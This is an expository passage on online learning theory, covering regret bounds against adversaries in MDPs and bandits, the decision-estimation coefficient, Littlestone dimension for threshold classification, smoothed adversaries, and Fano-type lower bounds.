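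For tabular MDPs with set-valued transitions, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. This setting is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum Markov game in which the learner doesn't see the opponent's actions, so the guaranteed value is the equilibrium value discussed earlier. They give the previous bound, due to Tian and colleagues, as H²(SAT²)^(1/3), which is of order T^(2/3), whereas Nguyen-Tang and Arora report it as √T. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, the new bound is about 450,000 and the old one about 2.7 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

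The new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and in 2025 it was still open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve √T regret. For linear bandits with set-valued models, Appel and Kosoy also obtain √T regret and reduce the dependence on the dimension of the model class from quadratic to linear. Their general upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret of order T^p for some p < 1.

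### Which bounds can be compared

A smaller regret bound means better performance only if the benchmark is the same.

| Limit on the adversary | Benchmark | Regret, main dependence |
|---|---|---|
| total change C, in transitions and rewards (Wei and colleagues) | best policy in the base MDP | √T + C |
| total change C, in transitions only (Jin and colleagues) | best fixed policy on the MDPs played | √T + C |
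| transitions change only at Λ known steps | best fixed policy on the MDPs played | √(A^(Λ+1) · T) |
| models come from one constraint set or group | best fixed decision on the models played | T · DEC of the union of hulls |
| distributions come from set-valued models | best guaranteed reward | √T for tabular MDPs |

For Markov policies, Jin and colleagues' budget C can be compared directly with the number of adversarial steps Λ, and neither is better in general. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and the adversary rewrites every transition in 1,000 out of a million episodes. C is at most 40,000, which is small compared with a million, but all 20 steps count as adversarial, so the bound that depends on Λ is exponential in the episode length H. If the adversary instead controls one step in every episode, C can be of order T while Λ is 1.

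The hybrid framework and the grouping of models give essentially the same measure when the comparison policy is fixed. Both cover adversarial steps, using one constraint set for each way of fixing the transitions at the other steps. If the learner didn't know which 2 of 20 steps were adversarial, there would be 190 times as many sets. This would add only about 5 to the logarithm of the number of sets, but it would also enlarge the class on which the DEC is computed. Neither approach covers a corruption budget, because a budget limits the total change over all rounds, while a constraint set limits each round separately.

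A bound on ordinary regret is also a bound on regret against the guaranteed value when nature respects a model M. The decision with the best guarantee then earns at least that guarantee in each round, so the best fixed decision in hindsight earns at least as much in total. The converse does not hold. In the example where arm 2 pays 0.9 and the model guarantees only 0.3, a learner who always pulls arm 1 has no regret against the guaranteed value but has ordinary regret of 0.4T.

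## What the decision-estimation coefficient does not measure

The convexified DEC gives upper and lower bounds on regret against an adversary, but the upper bound contains a factor ln|Π| that the lower bound lacks, and the lower bound holds only under restrictions on the algorithm and the models. These differences are small compared with the exponential gap between a fixed environment and an adversary for MDPs. In online classification, however, ln|Π| accounts for the whole gap.

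### Classifying points with a threshold

In each round of *online classification*, the learner predicts whether a point's label is 0 or 1 and then finds out the true label. For example, the point could be a patient's temperature and the label the result of a test for infection. Suppose the points are the numbers 1 to N and the decisions are thresholds. Threshold θ labels every point at or above θ as 1 and every point below it as 0. The reward is 1 for a correct label.

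A model here is a probability distribution over labelled points. The learner has full feedback because it sees the point and its label whatever it predicted. If the model class contains every such distribution, it equals its own convex hull, so the class and its hull have the same DEC. This suggests that an adversary does not make the problem harder.

In a fixed environment, where all points come from one distribution, the difficulty of classification is determined by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label, but cannot give label 1 to the lower of two points and label 0 to the higher one. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) gives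 an upper bound on regret of order √(VC · T) in this setting. For thresholds, the bound is of order √T, whether there are eight points or infinitely many.

### A binary search on eight points

An adversary can do more damage by choosing the order of the points. With N = 8, it can keep track of the thresholds that fit all the labels so far and always show a point that splits them in half:

1. It shows point 4, to which thresholds 1 to 4 give label 1 and thresholds 5 to 8 give label 0. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary reveals the label 0, and thresholds 5 to 8 remain.
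2. It shows point 6. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary reveals 1, and thresholds 5 and 6 remain.
3. It shows point 5. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary reveals 0, and only threshold 6 remains.

The learner has made three mistakes, and threshold 6 has made none. If the learner randomises, the adversary can toss a fair coin for each label, and the learner makes 1.5 mistakes on average.

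The number of rounds for which an adversary can do this is the *Littlestone dimension* of the class. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) defines it as the greatest depth of a tree of points in which every sequence of labels fits some function in the class. For N thresholds, it is log₂ N, rounded down.

In a longer game, the adversary can divide the T rounds into d blocks of T/d rounds, where d is the Littlestone dimension. It shows a single point throughout each block and tosses a fair coin for every label. By chance, one label comes up more often in the block, and always predicting that label would be right in about 0.4√(T/d) more rounds than guessing. The adversary then picks the next point so that some threshold still agrees with the majority label in every block. Over d blocks, these advantages add up to a regret of about 0.4√(dT).

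*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the optimal regret against a worst-case adversary is of order √(dT) for every class of functions with two labels. This removes a factor of √(log T) from an earlier upper bound by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari, 2026) extends the result to any number of labels, including infinitely many.

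If the points fill a continuous line, the search can go on forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. In every round, the adversary picks a new point between the thresholds that still fit all earlier labels and labels it by a coin toss. The learner is wrong half the time on average, but some threshold fits every label, so the expected regret is T/2. As *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) notes, a class with infinite Littlestone dimension is not learnable online even if one of its functions is always right.

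### Why the order matters

The table shows regret over 10,000 rounds when every label is a fair coin toss. Every learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average, so regret depends only on how well the best threshold fits the labels. In the third column the points come in random order, and in the fourth the adversary chooses them by binary search.

| Points | Littlestone dimension | Random order | Binary search | Guarantee of Hedge |
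|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 57 | 69 | 102 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 78 | 126 | 186 |
| about a million (2^20) | 20 | 79 | 178 | 263 |
| a continuous line | infinite | 79 | 5,000 | none |

With random points, regret levels off because moving the threshold past one example changes the number of correct labels by one, up or down. As the threshold moves, this number therefore follows a random walk of at most T steps, whose highest point is on average no more than about 0.8√T above its start.

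In the binary search, the learner finds out a point's majority label only after the adversary has finished with that point. If the adversary shuffled the same examples, the learner could use what it had learned about a point when that point came up again. The adversary doesn't need to react to the learner, since it can toss all the coins in advance and choose the points accordingly. But its choice of point has to depend on the labels in earlier blocks, and no static mixture can reproduce that dependence. If the adversary draws every example independently from one distribution, regret falls to order √T.

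### The same coefficient for every N

As shown earlier, under full feedback the DEC is at most 1/γ for any class of models, including any hull. For thresholds it is also at least about 1/(4γ). Suppose the reference model always shows the same point with a fair label, and the opponent shifts the probability of label 1 by Δ, up or down at random. The expected regret is then Δ and the information is about Δ², so the regret minus γ times the information is about Δ − γΔ², which is 1/(4γ) at Δ = 1/(2γ).

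The DEC of the convex hull is therefore of order 1/γ for every N ≥ 2, and also for the continuous line. For adversaries, the general lower bound gives √T, and the upper bound gives √(T ln N) because there are N decisions. For thresholds, regret matches the lower bound in a fixed environment and the upper bound against an adversary, so the gap between the two settings comes entirely from the factor ln|Π| = ln N.

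This factor doesn't always indicate a gap. Suppose the N decisions are unrelated, like forecasters who guess independently, and one is slightly better than the rest. Under full feedback the DEC is again at most 1/γ, but the learner needs regret of order √(T log N) even in a fixed environment, because it has to find the best of N candidates. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues note that in general one can neither remove ln|Π| from the upper bound nor add it to the lower bound.

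### Smoothed adversaries

The binary search requires the adversary to choose points very precisely. After 50 steps on the line from 0 to 1, the remaining interval is about 10^−15 wide. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari pointed out in their 2011 paper *Online Learning* that the number of mistakes is unlimited because the adversary can be infinitely precise. They proposed *smoothed* adversaries, whose choices include some noise.

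The standard version applies the smoothness condition from the previous section to each round's point, with the uniform distribution as the base. The probability that a point falls in any region is therefore at most 1/σ times the region's share of the line. The adversary can still choose the labels freely. When σ = 1, every point is uniformly random, and as σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears. When σ = 0.1, the adversary can confine its points to a tenth of the line, which takes about three halvings. A point then lands in an interval a millionth as long as the line with probability at most 1 in 100,000, so the search soon stalls.

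Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) prove in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* that regret is then of order √(VC · T · log(1/σ)), up to factors logarithmic in T, even if the adversary reacts to the learner. This bound is nearly optimal for some classes. On N points, every distribution satisfies the smoothness condition with σ = 1/N, so the formula again gives √(T log N) for thresholds.

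The proof replaces the infinite set of decisions with a finite one. For thresholds on the line, the learner runs Hedge on a grid of thresholds spaced σ/√T apart. With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the grid has 1,000 thresholds, and Hedge's regret against the best of them is at most 186. The best threshold on the whole line may lie between two grid thresholds, but its predictions differ from those of its neighbour only on points that fall between the two. The expected number of points in any given grid interval is at most √T, or 100.

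The best threshold depends on the data, however, so the learner needs a bound that holds for all intervals at once. For general classes and adaptive adversaries, Haghtalab and colleagues obtain such a bound by comparing the adversary's points with uniform ones. Suppose the adversary picks a point uniformly from some region that covers a tenth of the line. Among 150 uniform points, at least one almost certainly lands in that region, and a random choice among those that do has the same distribution as the adversary's point. If we draw 150 independent uniform points for each of the adversary's 10,000 points, the resulting 1.5 million can therefore be made to include all of the adversary's points with probability above 99.8%. If many of the adversary's points then fell in one short interval, at least as many of the uniform points would too, and that rarely happens.

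Smoothing leaves the DEC at order 1/γ for every σ, but it changes the number of decisions the learner has to distinguish, and therefore the logarithm that multiplies T.

The learner in this argument knows which distribution the adversary's choices must stay close to. If it does not, σ matters much more. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) proves that for a class made of d copies of the thresholds, some smoothed adversary forces at least

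min( (1/12) · √(dT(1 − σ)/σ), T/24 )

mistakes, even though one function in the class makes none. For a single copy and a million rounds, this is 829 mistakes at σ = 0.01 and 8,333 at σ = 0.0001. The factor √log(1/σ) in the bound for a known distribution would rise by only about 40%. Infinitely many labels are another limit. *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (2024) shows that smoothed adversaries can then make a class harder to learn than it is from independent random examples.

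Blanchard and colleagues determine how far one can relax the smoothness condition. The adversary may choose any distribution from a family 𝒰. The family is *generalised smooth* if there is a base distribution μ₀ and a function ρ, with ρ(ε) tending to 0 as ε does, such that

μ(A) ≤ ρ(μ₀(A)) for every μ in 𝒰 and every region A.

Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(ε) = ε/σ. With ρ(ε) = √ε, the adversary could give a region with base probability 1% a probability of up to 10%. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) showed that every class with finite VC dimension is learnable under this condition. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary for learning all such classes. Without it, the adversary can give some fixed probability to any one of infinitely many separate regions. It can then order these regions and run a binary search on them, as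 if each were a single point.

One can also leave the adversary unrestricted and weaken the benchmark. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) does this to obtain regret bounds that depend on the VC dimension.

### Infinitely many decisions

The 2022 upper bound assumes that Π is finite. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues say they made this assumption to simplify applying a minimax theorem, and they expect a more general result based on *covers*, finite sets of decisions that approximate all the others. Chen, Foster and colleagues say that a finite cover can replace a finite Π in their upper bound.

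Thresholds on the continuous line show that some such condition is necessary. Their convexified DEC is at most 1/γ, and the class contains a model under which all decisions are equally good, for instance one with fair labels everywhere. The class therefore meets the other conditions under which the 2022 theorem guarantees regret of order T^p for some p < 1, yet an adversary can force regret of T/2. No finite grid of thresholds helps, because an unrestricted adversary can place all its points between two neighbouring thresholds of the grid.

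A binary search that lasts for all T rounds needs 2^T thresholds, so ln|Π| is about 0.69T. The theorem allows Π to grow with T, but this is just above the permitted rate.

A finite set of decisions can also be too large to compute with. For the million thresholds in the table, ln|Π| is only 13.9, but ExO⁺ has to keep a million weights, and its running time is linear in |Π|. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues leave a more efficient method to future work.

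### Tails and localisation

The 2022 lower bound includes the root mean square of the regret as well as its mean. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues also state it for algorithms they call *sub-Chebychev*. An algorithm is sub-Chebychev with parameter R if the probability that its regret exceeds t is at most R²/t² for every t. If R = 1,000, the probability that regret exceeds 10,000 is at most 1%. For any sub-Chebychev algorithm, R must be at least of the order of the lower bound.

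This requirement is milder than that of the main 2021 bound, which is meaningful only for algorithms whose probability of large regret falls exponentially. It still excludes Exp3, which occasionally has linear regret. This can make the root mean square of its regret of order T, so the theorem gives no useful bound on its expected regret. Lattimore (2022) proved a different lower bound, based on a version of the information ratio, that applies to expected regret and always has the right dependence on T. But Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues point out that this bound can be too small by a power of the number of decisions, so it doesn't show how regret depends on quantities such as the dimension.

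Localisation limits the opponent to models whose best decision earns at most γ/(4T) more than the reference model's best decision. With γ = 10,000 and a million rounds, that limit is 0.0025. In a general class, the limit can exclude all the hard models, and Foster, Golowich and Han note that it can make the 2021 lower bound arbitrarily loose. A convex hull is less vulnerable if it contains a model in which all decisions have equal rewards, because mixing a hard model with that one shrinks the margins to within the limit. The proof of the learnability theorem uses this kind of mixing.

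The constrained DEC removes both restrictions in fixed environments, and one can apply its lower bound to the class co(ℳ). Since an adversary can imitate any model in co(ℳ), expected regret against it is at least of order

T · dec^c_ε(co(ℳ)), with ε of order √(1/T),

up to logarithms and additional terms of order √T. Chen and Rakhlin's lower bound for restricted adversaries includes this as the case in which the adversary may use every model in ℳ. The restrictions therefore came from the method of proof and not from the problem. In the upper bound, localisation was still an open question for adversaries in 2022, although it was already possible in fixed environments.

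### The cost of estimation

Even with the constrained DEC, the upper and lower bounds for fixed environments differ by a factor that comes from estimating the model. Let T^DEC(ℳ, Δ) be 1/ε², where ε is the largest value at which the constrained DEC is at most Δ. This is the DEC-based estimate of the number of rounds needed for an average regret of Δ. Up to logarithmic factors, and under a mild condition on how the coefficient shrinks, the number of rounds the learner needs lies between T^DEC and T^DEC · ln|ℳ|. For linear bandits in d dimensions, T^DEC is of order d/Δ², but the true number is of order d²/Δ². With d = 20 and Δ = 0.1, these are 2,000 and 40,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

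Chen and colleagues trace the gap to the lower bound, which compares the reference model with one alternative at a time, like Le Cam's two-point method in statistics. Fano's method considers many alternatives together. Identifying one of m equally likely models takes about ln m units of information, so if each round provides at most C units, the learner needs about (ln m)/C rounds.

The classical form of Fano's method requires that no decision be good for two of the models, which rarely holds in bandits and reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues replace this condition with a milder one. They run the algorithm on "ghost data" from a reference model that does not depend on the true one, and ask how often the resulting decision is good for a randomly chosen true model. If this is rare, an algorithm that succeeds on the real data must have obtained enough information from that data to explain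 its higher success rate.

This leads to the *fractional covering number*,

N_frac(ℳ, Δ) = min over p, max over M in ℳ, of 1 / p(decisions with regret at most Δ under M).

It is the inverse of the best guaranteed chance of choosing a good decision blindly, so for bandits it is the inverse of the generalised maximin volume. Suppose that every model is within Kullback–Leibler divergence C of one reference model, whatever the decision. Then no algorithm can reliably find a decision with regret below Δ in fewer than

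(ln N_frac(ℳ, 2Δ) − 2) / (2C)

rounds. For bandits with means between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise of variance 1, C is 1/2. With a million unrelated arms, this gives a bound of only 12 rounds, because it doesn't account for the difficulty of exploring. The DEC does, so Chen and colleagues combine the two. Up to logarithms and under regularity conditions, the number of rounds needed in a fixed environment is

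- at least the larger of T^DEC(ℳ, Δ) and ln N_frac(ℳ, 2Δ)/C;
- at most T^DEC(co(ℳ), Δ) · ln N_frac(ℳ, Δ/2).

If ℳ is convex and C is bounded by a constant, both bounds depend on essentially the same two quantities, but one bound takes their maximum and the other their product. The product of two numbers is at most the square of the larger, so the bounds match up to a quadratic factor.

For a convex class, the upper bound with ln N_frac is never worse than one with ln|ℳ| or ln|Π|, and it can be much better. For concave rewards in d dimensions, the logarithm of the number of models (counted up to a small approximation error) is exponential in d, while ln N_frac is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. In problems where the learner sees a context before choosing one of A actions, ln|Π| is ln A times the number of contexts, while ln N_frac can stay bounded even with infinitely many contexts.

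Convexity is a serious restriction in fixed environments. The class of tabular MDPs isn't convex, and its convex hull has an exponential DEC, so the upper bound is useless for a fixed MDP. The hull can't be dropped, since Chen and colleagues cite a class of partially observable MDPs for which the number of rounds needed is not polynomial in T^DEC(ℳ) and ln|Π|. For adversaries, however, the relevant class is co(ℳ), which is always convex. When C is bounded, the theorem therefore determines, up to a quadratic factor, how long a learner needs for the hardest static mixture, and such a factor cannot turn an exponential number of rounds into a polynomial one.

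The table compares the bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms of 1/Δ. The last column is the number of rounds needed in a fixed environment.

| Class | T^DEC | ln N_frac | Lower bound | Upper bound | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N unrelated arms | N/Δ² | ln N | N/Δ² | N ln N/Δ² | N/Δ² |
| Linear rewards, d dimensions | d/Δ² | d | d/Δ² | d²/Δ² | d²/Δ² |
| Thresholds on N points | 1/Δ² | ln N | 1/Δ² | ln N/Δ² | 1/Δ² |

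For linear bandits, the general lower bound is still too small by a factor of d. Chen and colleagues can recover the correct rate from their version of Fano's method, but only by using Rajaraman and colleagues' calculation of how much information an algorithm can collect over all T rounds.

For thresholds, the upper bound is too large in a fixed environment, and the condition on C fails. For each threshold θ above 1, take a model that produces only the points θ − 1 and θ, with labels 0 and 1, so that every other threshold is wrong at least half the time. For θ = 1, a model that produces only point 1 with label 1 has the same effect. A blind guess therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/N, and N_frac equals N. But no two of these models ever produce the same labelled point, so any reference model must give at least one model's points a total probability of at most 1/N, and C is at least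 ln N. A single example can then reveal the right threshold, which is why the learner doesn't need extra rounds for the large number of candidates. The adversary's binary search prevents this by releasing the information one bit at a time, and the learner then needs on the order of ln N/Δ² rounds.
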